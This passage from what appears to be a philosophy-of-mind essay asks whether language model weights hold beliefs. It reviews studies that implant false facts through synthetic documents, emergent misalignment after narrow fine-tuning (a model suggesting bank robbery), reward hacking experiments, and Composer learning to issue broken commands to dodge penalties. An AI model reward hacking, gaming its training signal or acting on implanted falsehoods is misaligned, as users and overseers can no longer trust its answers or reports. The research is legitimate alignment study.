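A model can give the new answer without having the rest of the belief. Slocum and colleagues found that models trained on paraphrases of a single description did about as well on direct questions as models trained on many kinds of document, but substantially worse on questions about what followed from the fact. Training in many settings may lead a network to use one mechanism for all of them, as Budding requires for tacit knowledge, although the experiment didn't look for such a mechanism.

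After one pass through the documents, a rank-one addition to the weights implanted facts much less well than a rank-64 addition, but after ten passes it worked well. A very simple change to each matrix can therefore produce a belief that affects answers about ovens, bakeries and budgets.

Signs of a document's reliability affected the models less than they would affect a careful reader. The researchers put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. This weakened belief in the obvious falsehoods but had little or no effect on belief in the more plausible ones, even though the models easily recognised the documents as false when asked. Replacing invented experts with famous ones, or removing the experts, made no clear difference.

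Pylyshyn would take this as evidence that the change wasn't a rational response to what the model already believed. The model's earlier opinions did have some influence, since the probability it gave a false claim before training predicted fairly well how strongly it came to hold that claim. But this might mean only that an unlikely answer needs a larger change to become likely. It is therefore safer to say that the model acquired a belief than that it changed its mind, which would be misleading if it implied that the documents persuaded the model.

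### Beliefs that depend on a prompt

A small change in training can teach a model a conditional response where it would otherwise have formed a belief. In another experiment, Slocum and colleagues trained models on conversations that opened with an instruction to pretend that a false description was true. When they removed the instruction and asked ordinary questions, the models no longer gave the false answers, because they had learned to give them only when pretending.

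In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) deliberately trained this kind of dependence. They began each training example with a false fact between two markers, followed by a document written as if the fact were true. They then put a new false fact between the markers and counted how often the model acted on it without mentioning the prompt. On simple questions, the rate rose from 9 per cent for the original model to 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after training on 10,000.

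This model had not learned the new facts during training, so its weights alone cannot be the basis for believing them. It had learned something closer to a rule, stored in its weights, for treating whatever is between the markers as something it knows. The facts themselves are in the context. If the result is a belief, it belongs to the weights and the context together and ends when an operator deletes the fact.

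The model also held these beliefs less firmly than models that had each been trained on documents about one fact, giving way more often when a user said that authoritative sources disagreed. Sutradhar and Roger also used a tool that translates activations into the words they make more likely, and checked for words such as "false" and "wrong". These words were common when the original model processed a false fact, but rare when the tuned model processed one between the markers. So a model can give up a belief under argument even when its activations show no sign of disbelief.

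The models trained on one fact each became worse at telling real people, places and things from invented ones, while their scores on three general tests of ability stayed about the same. Implanting a single belief left most of the machine table's properties unchanged but altered some that had nothing to do with the fact.

### Whether an implanted belief guides later learning

A more demanding test is whether the implanted belief affects what the model learns in later training. Jose and Stastny (2026) ran this test in *Shallow Beliefs*, using a belief about reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in a test instead of doing the task. Models that learn to reward hack in training sometimes become deceptive or harmful in other settings. Telling the model during training that the hacks are acceptable can prevent this, presumably because the model then doesn't treat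 them as bad behaviour.

Jose and Stastny tried to put the same message into the weights beforehand. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, applied this view in related tasks and defended it in debates. Next they trained it on 103 coding problems whose faulty tests it could cheat.

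The belief implanted with synthetic documents didn't protect the models from becoming misaligned when they learned to reward hack. On a misalignment scale from 0 to 1, they scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while models that learned the same hacks without the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36. An instruction in the prompt did keep the scores low. Synthetic documents could still steer later learning when they linked reward hacking to an ethical stance that the model hadn't connected with it before. Jose and Stastny conclude that the documents can add an association more reliably than they can override one.

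This is good evidence that passing the usual tests doesn't determine how a model will learn, but weaker evidence that the model lacked the belief. As with the networks that compute the same function but learn differently, a disposition to learn may not be part of a belief. A person can sincerely think a practice is harmless and still be corrupted by engaging in it. And the belief here was a judgment about what is acceptable, which may work differently from a belief about cakes.

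### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change answers on subjects that the training examples never mentioned. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with replies that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, as Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) recount in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

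Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect after training on bad advice about health, law, car repair and other subjects. A model trained on bad advice about cars suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. This suggestion is hard to explain by a new belief about cars, or even about banks.

To look for another explanation, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into a large set of features, few of which are active at once. They compared the features before and after fine-tuning and found that one of those that had become more active is normally active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding this "toxic persona" feature to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations made such answers less common.

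Wang and colleagues propose that the original training taught the model to imitate many characters. A malicious character is more likely to give bad advice, so strengthening that character lowers the loss on the new examples. The model then also takes on the character's other habits.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested this account on four open models. They fine-tuned each on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security. On eight unrelated questions, between 17 and 35 per cent of the tuned models' answers were misaligned, compared with less than 1 per cent for models trained on good answers. Strengthening a single feature in one aligned Gemma model raised the rate to 62 per cent, while strengthening randomly chosen features had almost no effect.

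They also searched a million web documents for the texts that most activated these features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning a model on the stories didn't reliably make it misaligned, but fine-tuning it on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. So further training on stories about villains seems to matter less than training on villainous answers given in the assistant's role.

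These results are better explained by a new condition than by a new belief. The malicious character was available before fine-tuning, and the training made it appear in response to ordinary questions. Consistent with this, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the activations a question produced before the narrow training partly predicted how misaligned the tuned model's answer would be.

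Brief retraining also supports this interpretation. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it for 35 small steps on correct examples. After training on secure code, 0.1 per cent of its answers were still misaligned, compared with 0.5 per cent after training on good health advice, which had nothing to do with code. But after longer retraining, the model given health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the model given secure code. The health advice had suppressed the misaligned character without fully removing the habit of writing insecure code that brought it out.

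None of this shows what the misaligned models believed. A model that recommends robbing a bank may still contain the information that robbers usually go to prison. If each conversation produces a separate agent, as Goldstein and Levinstein suggest, we could say that fine-tuning changed which agent the weights usually produce.

### Old abilities beneath new behaviour

In 2023, before these studies, Jain and colleagues argued that fine-tuning often leaves a model's old abilities in place and adds only a thin "wrapper" around them.

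Their clearest experiment used small transformers that had learned to count letters in a string. They took a model that was good at counting a's and fine-tuned it to count b's, using strings that always had exactly one more b than a. A model can get all of these right by counting the a's and adding 1. This method gives the correct answer, 3, for "aabbb", but it gives 2 instead of 4 for "abbbb".

The tuned models did well on new strings that followed the pattern and badly on strings that broke it. Probes could still read the number of a's from the models' activations. When the researchers removed 5 to 15 neurons, models that had been tuned with small steps went back to counting a's. This is an almost pure case of a new rule for using an old ability. The pruning result is especially strong evidence, because deleting neurons could hardly have taught the models to count again.

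Jain and colleagues also studied models that write simple stories. They fine-tuned some to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. For comparison, they used a model whose original training had never included twists.

| Steps of retraining | Stories with a twist, after one method of removal | Stories with a twist, model that never learned them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
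| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

Both models seemed equally unable to write twists at the start, but the one that had once been able to write them improved faster. Fast relearning is weaker evidence than pruning that the old ability survived whole, because the weights might have kept only some parts that were useful for rebuilding it.

Fine-tuning doesn't always produce a wrapper around the underlying computation. Larger training steps could change the computation itself, particularly when the new strings didn't allow a shortcut. The implanted facts probably spread further because the documents were many and varied, and because a model that learned only a trick for one type of question would have predicted most of those documents badly.

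### Traces in unrelated text

A standing belief should be inactive most of the time, but what a model gains from narrow fine-tuning is often active even on unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran original and tuned models on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. For a model trained on false facts about cakes, these differences corresponded to words such as "culinary", although the texts had nothing to do with baking.

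When given the differences, a language model that hadn't been told what the 33 tuned models had learned identified the general subject for 91 per cent of them. Without the differences, it did so for only 39 per cent, even after questioning each model up to 50 times.

Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by making text about cakes more likely in every context. When they replaced the part of the tuned models' activations containing the traces with the corresponding part from the original models, predictions of the training documents got worse, but predictions of ordinary text got better in two of three models.

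Narrow fine-tuning therefore produces, in part, a constant push towards a subject, which is neither a belief about that subject nor a rule for using such a belief. The push can make a fact look more deeply held than it is, because the model brings it up so readily. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the trace. In two small models the implanted facts largely survived, so the push and the belief are at least partly separate, but in a third the facts became weaker too. Slocum and colleagues had included ordinary text in their main experiments, so a constant push is unlikely to explain most of their results.

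### Whether it is still the same subject

Someone could reply that none of these experiments helps settle the original dispute. Fine-tuning replaces the machine under description A and only changes its state under description C, but the experimental results would be the same under either description.

This reply is right that no probe can detect whether a tuned model is the same subject as the original. But how we describe the model doesn't affect whether it will give the right oven temperature in code, or whether an old ability returns when someone removes ten neurons. People who disagree about identity can agree on which dispositions fine-tuning removed, added or only hid.

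Description C also counts too much as one subject. Training turns random weights into GPT-2 through many small steps, and further training could turn GPT-2 into a model that shares none of its beliefs. If being connected by training steps were enough, the random weights, GPT-2, and the later model would all be one subject that had changed its mind. Presumably, most of the beliefs should also have to survive each change, as they do when a person learns something. That requirement makes the standing-belief reading depend on the properties that the table-property reading tracks.

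Copying raises a further problem, because Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of Llama 3.3 and the original remained available. An operator could run the original next to the copy that believes cakes should be baked at 450°F, and the two would disagree. They can't be one subject that has changed its mind, because the original hasn't changed. If two copies with different implanted facts were each the same subject as the original, they would also be the same subject as each other.

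A defender of the standing-belief reading can avoid this by treating the models as a lineage. Each tuned copy would inherit its ancestor's beliefs, except those that fine-tuning changed. Saying that "the model" changed its mind would then be a loose way of saying that a tuned copy's beliefs differ from its ancestor's.

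## Models that change their weights during use

Fine-tuning changes a model between periods of use, and each tuned copy then runs on frozen weights. Researchers have also built networks in which some weights change while the network processes input or generates output. Those weights cannot be a fixed rule, so these networks are useful for testing both interpretations.

### Fast weights

The idea is about as old as 1980s connectionism. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) traces it to von der Malsburg, who in 1981 combined slow weights, the same in every context, with fast weights that depended on the context. In *Learning to Control Fast-Weight Memories* (1992), Schmidhuber used one network to control the fast weights of another.

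In a simple version, the slow network multiplies each input by trained matrices to get a key $k$, a value $v$ and a query $q$. It then updates the fast weights $W$ and uses them to compute the output $y$:

$$W_i = W_{i-1} + v_i k_i^\top, \qquad y_i = W_i q_i.$$

Schlag and colleagues point out that this is linear attention written another way. In the earlier regression example, the keys were 1 and 2 and the values were 2 and 4, so the fast weight goes from 0 to 2 and then to 10. A query of 3 gives 30, and multiplying by the constant factor of 0.2 gives 6, the same answer as before. The earlier calculation kept both examples and multiplied each by the query, whereas the fast-weight network can discard them and keep only the 10. Unlike in an implicit update, the weight actually changes, but nobody could tell from the answers which calculation a network had used.

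Simple addition works badly when a new fact replaces an old one. Suppose a user says that her train leaves at six and later corrects this to seven. If both statements have the same key, of length 1, the memory will return 13. Schlag and colleagues therefore use a rule that first looks up what the key returns now, and adds only a share $\beta$ of the difference:

$$W_i = W_{i-1} + \beta_i\,(v_i - W_{i-1}k_i)\,k_i^\top.$$

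With $\beta = 1$ the memory returns 7, and with $\beta = 0.5$ it returns 6.5. The slow network computes $\beta$ for each input, so the slow weights determine how much a new statement overrides an old one.

### Layers that train as they read

Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, replaced the addition with a step of training. Each of their layers contains a small model $f$ with its own weights $W$. For every token vector $x_t$, the layer takes a gradient step on

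$$\ell(W; x_t) = \lVert f(\theta_K x_t; W) - \theta_V x_t\rVert^2.$$

The small model learns to predict one view of the token from another. Ordinary training sets the matrices $\theta_K$ and $\theta_V$, which then stay fixed and determine the small model's learning task for each text. Sun and colleagues write that, in the training of the larger network, $W$ is "merely a hidden state, not a parameter".

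Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, dropped the separate losses and trained on the text directly. Their model's attention covers only the latest 8,000 or so tokens. As it reads a longer text, it predicts each token, and after every batch of about 1,000 tokens it updates some of its weights:

$$W_i = W_{i-1} - \eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{t \in \text{batch } i} \nabla \ell_t(W_{i-1}).$$

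Here $b$ is the number of tokens in a batch and $\ell_t$ is the usual loss for token $t$. Only feed-forward weights in the last quarter of the layers change. Each of those layers also has a second, frozen feed-forward part, which protects what the model learned in its original training. When generating text, the model trains on its own output in the same way once it has produced a full batch.

Suppose the two-token model reads 10010 and takes a training step of size 1 after each token it has to predict, starting with the third. The first time it reaches the context 10, it gives a probability of 0.88 that the next token is 1. The second time, at the end of the sequence, that probability is 0.67, because a 0 followed the first time. The window holds the same two tokens both times, so the window alone is no longer the machine's state.

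Tandon and colleagues trained the starting weights $W_0$ to give a low loss after such updates rather than before them. In a small test network without attention, updates helped only slightly when the starting weights came from ordinary training, but with starting weights trained this way, the network did almost as well as one with full attention.

The two-weight models at (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) compute the same function but learn differently, so their answers differed only after further training. If they changed their own weights during a conversation, a user could see their answers diverge. Each model's disposition to learn would then be part of its disposition to answer, and even a surface dispositionalist would have to treat the two models differently.

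### What the updated weights retain

Tandon and colleagues tested models with 3 billion weights on books. On texts of 128,000 tokens, their model predicted the next token slightly better on average than a transformer with full attention, and processed the text 2.7 times faster. On texts of 8,000 tokens, training it took 3.4 times as long as training a full-attention model.

The self-training model found a passkey hidden in 128,000 tokens of unrelated text only 6 per cent of the time, while the transformer with full attention found it 99 per cent of the time. The self-training model's window covers about 6 per cent of such a text, and a model with the same window and no updates scored 7 per cent. So the updates seem not to have helped the model recall arbitrary details, although they did help with prediction. A user's remark about her six o'clock train might be lost in the same way once it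 had left the window.

The next text starts from $W_0$ again, so nothing the model learned in one conversation carries over to another unless an operator saves the changed weights. If the model formed a belief about the user's train, that belief would be based partly on its changed weights, but it would last no longer than one based on a sentence in the prompt. Being in the weights is therefore not enough to make a belief last.

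### Models that write their own lessons

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, made changes that do last. Their system, SEAL, gives a model a passage and asks it to list what follows from it. The list is a "self-edit", SE, and the system fine-tunes the model on the list together with the passage:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \mathrm{SFT}(\theta, \mathrm{SE}).$$

SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, done here with low-rank additions to the weights. The researchers then test the updated model on questions about the passage without showing it the passage. They use reinforcement learning to train the model to write more lists like the ones that led to the best scores.

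The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, after an update on a single passage.

| Training text | Correct answers without the passage |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% |
| Passage and the model's own list, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% |
| Passage and a list by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| Passage and the model's own list, after reinforcement learning (SEAL) | 47.0% |

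The model learned almost nothing from the passage alone. This fits Slocum and colleagues' finding that an implanted fact generalizes further when the training documents present it in many ways.

In another test, a smaller model chose its own training settings for visual puzzles. After reinforcement learning, 72.5 per cent of its self-edits (29 out of 40) led to a correct answer, compared with 20 per cent before. The test used only eight puzzles, with five self-edits for each, and the puzzles were selected because the model could solve them with the right settings.

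SEAL partly answers Helton's objection that frozen weights never respond to evidence. The list a model writes depends on what it already knows, so its own inferences partly determine how the passage changes its weights. This is closer to changing one's mind than training on 40,000 documents prepared by somebody else is. However, no step checks whether the passage is true. SEAL rewards the model for absorbing whatever it reads, whereas a person can remember a doubtful article without believing it.

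The updates also interfere with each other. When Zweiger and colleagues applied a series of them, the model's accuracy on earlier passages gradually fell.

### What deployed models do in late 2026

No widely used chatbot seems to update its weights during a conversation. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, November 2026) still describes language models as normally trained and then frozen. It introduces a paper of the same name by Jiajun Fan and colleagues, about a 27-billion-weight model that adjusts its own weights. They tested the model by having it repair a deliberately damaged version of itself. Downes thinks the paper could be a turning point. But repairing damage is a narrower task than learning from experience, because an undamaged model shows what the right result would be.

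One obstacle to changing a model's weights during use is forgetting. New training can suddenly overwrite much of what a network knew, according to the news outlet Transformer, but Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted that the field would find a satisfying solution in 2026. Companies also have a reason to prefer frozen weights. In *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, Gabe Goodhart of IBM says that frozen weights help to build trust, because a model that worked yesterday should work today. A model that kept learning might behave differently for different users.

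Frequent retraining may be the closest thing to an exception. Daily Dose of Data Science reports that in March 2026 the coding-software company Cursor described such a system for its model Composer. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, the company collects billions of tokens from user sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights and tests the result. It can release a new version as often as every five hours.

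A Composer user's reaction can therefore affect the weights within a day, but only as a tiny part of a pooled update that reaches everyone. At one point Cursor discarded training examples with invalid commands, so Composer wasn't penalized for them. Training then gave Composer a habit of issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, rather than a new belief about anyone's code. When a chatbot remembers a particular user between conversations, the usual explanation still seems to be stored text.

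### The comparison with brains

Brains have no point at which training ends and the connections between neurons, called synapses, are frozen. Synapses differ in how readily they change, but probably none is permanently fixed. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly, while the neocortex changes gradually. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, suggest that fast weights resemble synapses that hold short-term memories by changing from moment to moment, whereas a conventional network's weights all stay fixed after training.

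If people are Putnam's automata, their synapses must be part of their state, because such an automaton can learn only by changing its state. Their machine table would depend on whatever governs how neurons fire and how synapses change. We would also expect synapses to hold the basis of a person's standing beliefs. So the part of a brain most like a model's weights belongs to the state, as the weights do under description C.

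A defender of the machine-table reading could reply that a model's weights differ from synapses because they are frozen, but freezing alone doesn't turn the basis of a belief into a mere rule. Suppose a drug stopped a woman's synapses from changing for an hour without otherwise affecting her thinking. She would form no lasting memories in that time, but she would surely still believe that Paris is the capital of France. Some people with severe amnesia form almost no new lasting memories for years, and we don't doubt that they believe many things they learned earlier. Helton could answer that even these people can reconsider an opinion while they keep the evidence in mind, but the same seems true of a model with the evidence in its context.

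### A role that different parts can fill

In all these systems, something stays fixed while the weights change.

| System | What changes | What determines the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Context and cache | All the weights and the inference code |
| Fast-weight network | Fast weights | Slow weights and the update rule |
| End-to-end test-time training | Recent text and some feed-forward weights | The other weights and the update rule |
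| SEAL | The model's weights, after each passage | The fine-tuning procedure |

Weights that change within a conversation are part of the machine's state, and the rule that updates them serves as part of the machine table. In the model by Tandon and colleagues, $W_0$ becomes part of the starting state. One could instead count the whole text as the state, because the text and $W_0$ determine all later weights. The changed weights would then be a stored result that saves computation, like the cache, and $W_0$ would be part of the machine again. Either way, the changed weights are not part of the table.

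If we instead say that every update produces a new machine, we need a rule for which machine comes next, and that rule would serve as the machine table for the whole series. Zweiger and colleagues similarly had to count the weights as part of the state when they set up SEAL's reinforcement learning, because the reward for a self-edit depends on the weights at the time.

A more radical system might also change its update rule. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program, but that SEAL's self-edits supply only data and settings to a fixed update procedure. Even without that restriction, a system would need something to run the programs it wrote, as Fodor and Pylyshyn argued about computers.

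These cases suggest that "machine table" names a role that a component can play, not a kind of component. A feed-forward matrix helps determine the transitions in GPT-2, but a matrix of the same kind is part of the state in the model by Tandon and colleagues, because the rest of the system changes it as the model runs. This difference would remain even if the two matrices held the same numbers. The division is even less clear in Hope, an experimental Google model described by IBM, because its parts update at several different rates. Some of its weights could be state over a long document but fixed over a single sentence.

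Someone who reads GPT-2's weights as its machine table can accept all this. The machine table is a role, like goalkeeper, which any player could fill but one particular player does fill during a match. In an ordinary model, the weights fill the machine table's role while they stay frozen, with help from the architecture and the sampling settings. For Composer that may be only five hours, which is still long enough for most conversations. This reply is right about ordinary models, but it doesn't rule out that the weights are also standing beliefs, just as a goalkeeper can also be the team's captain.
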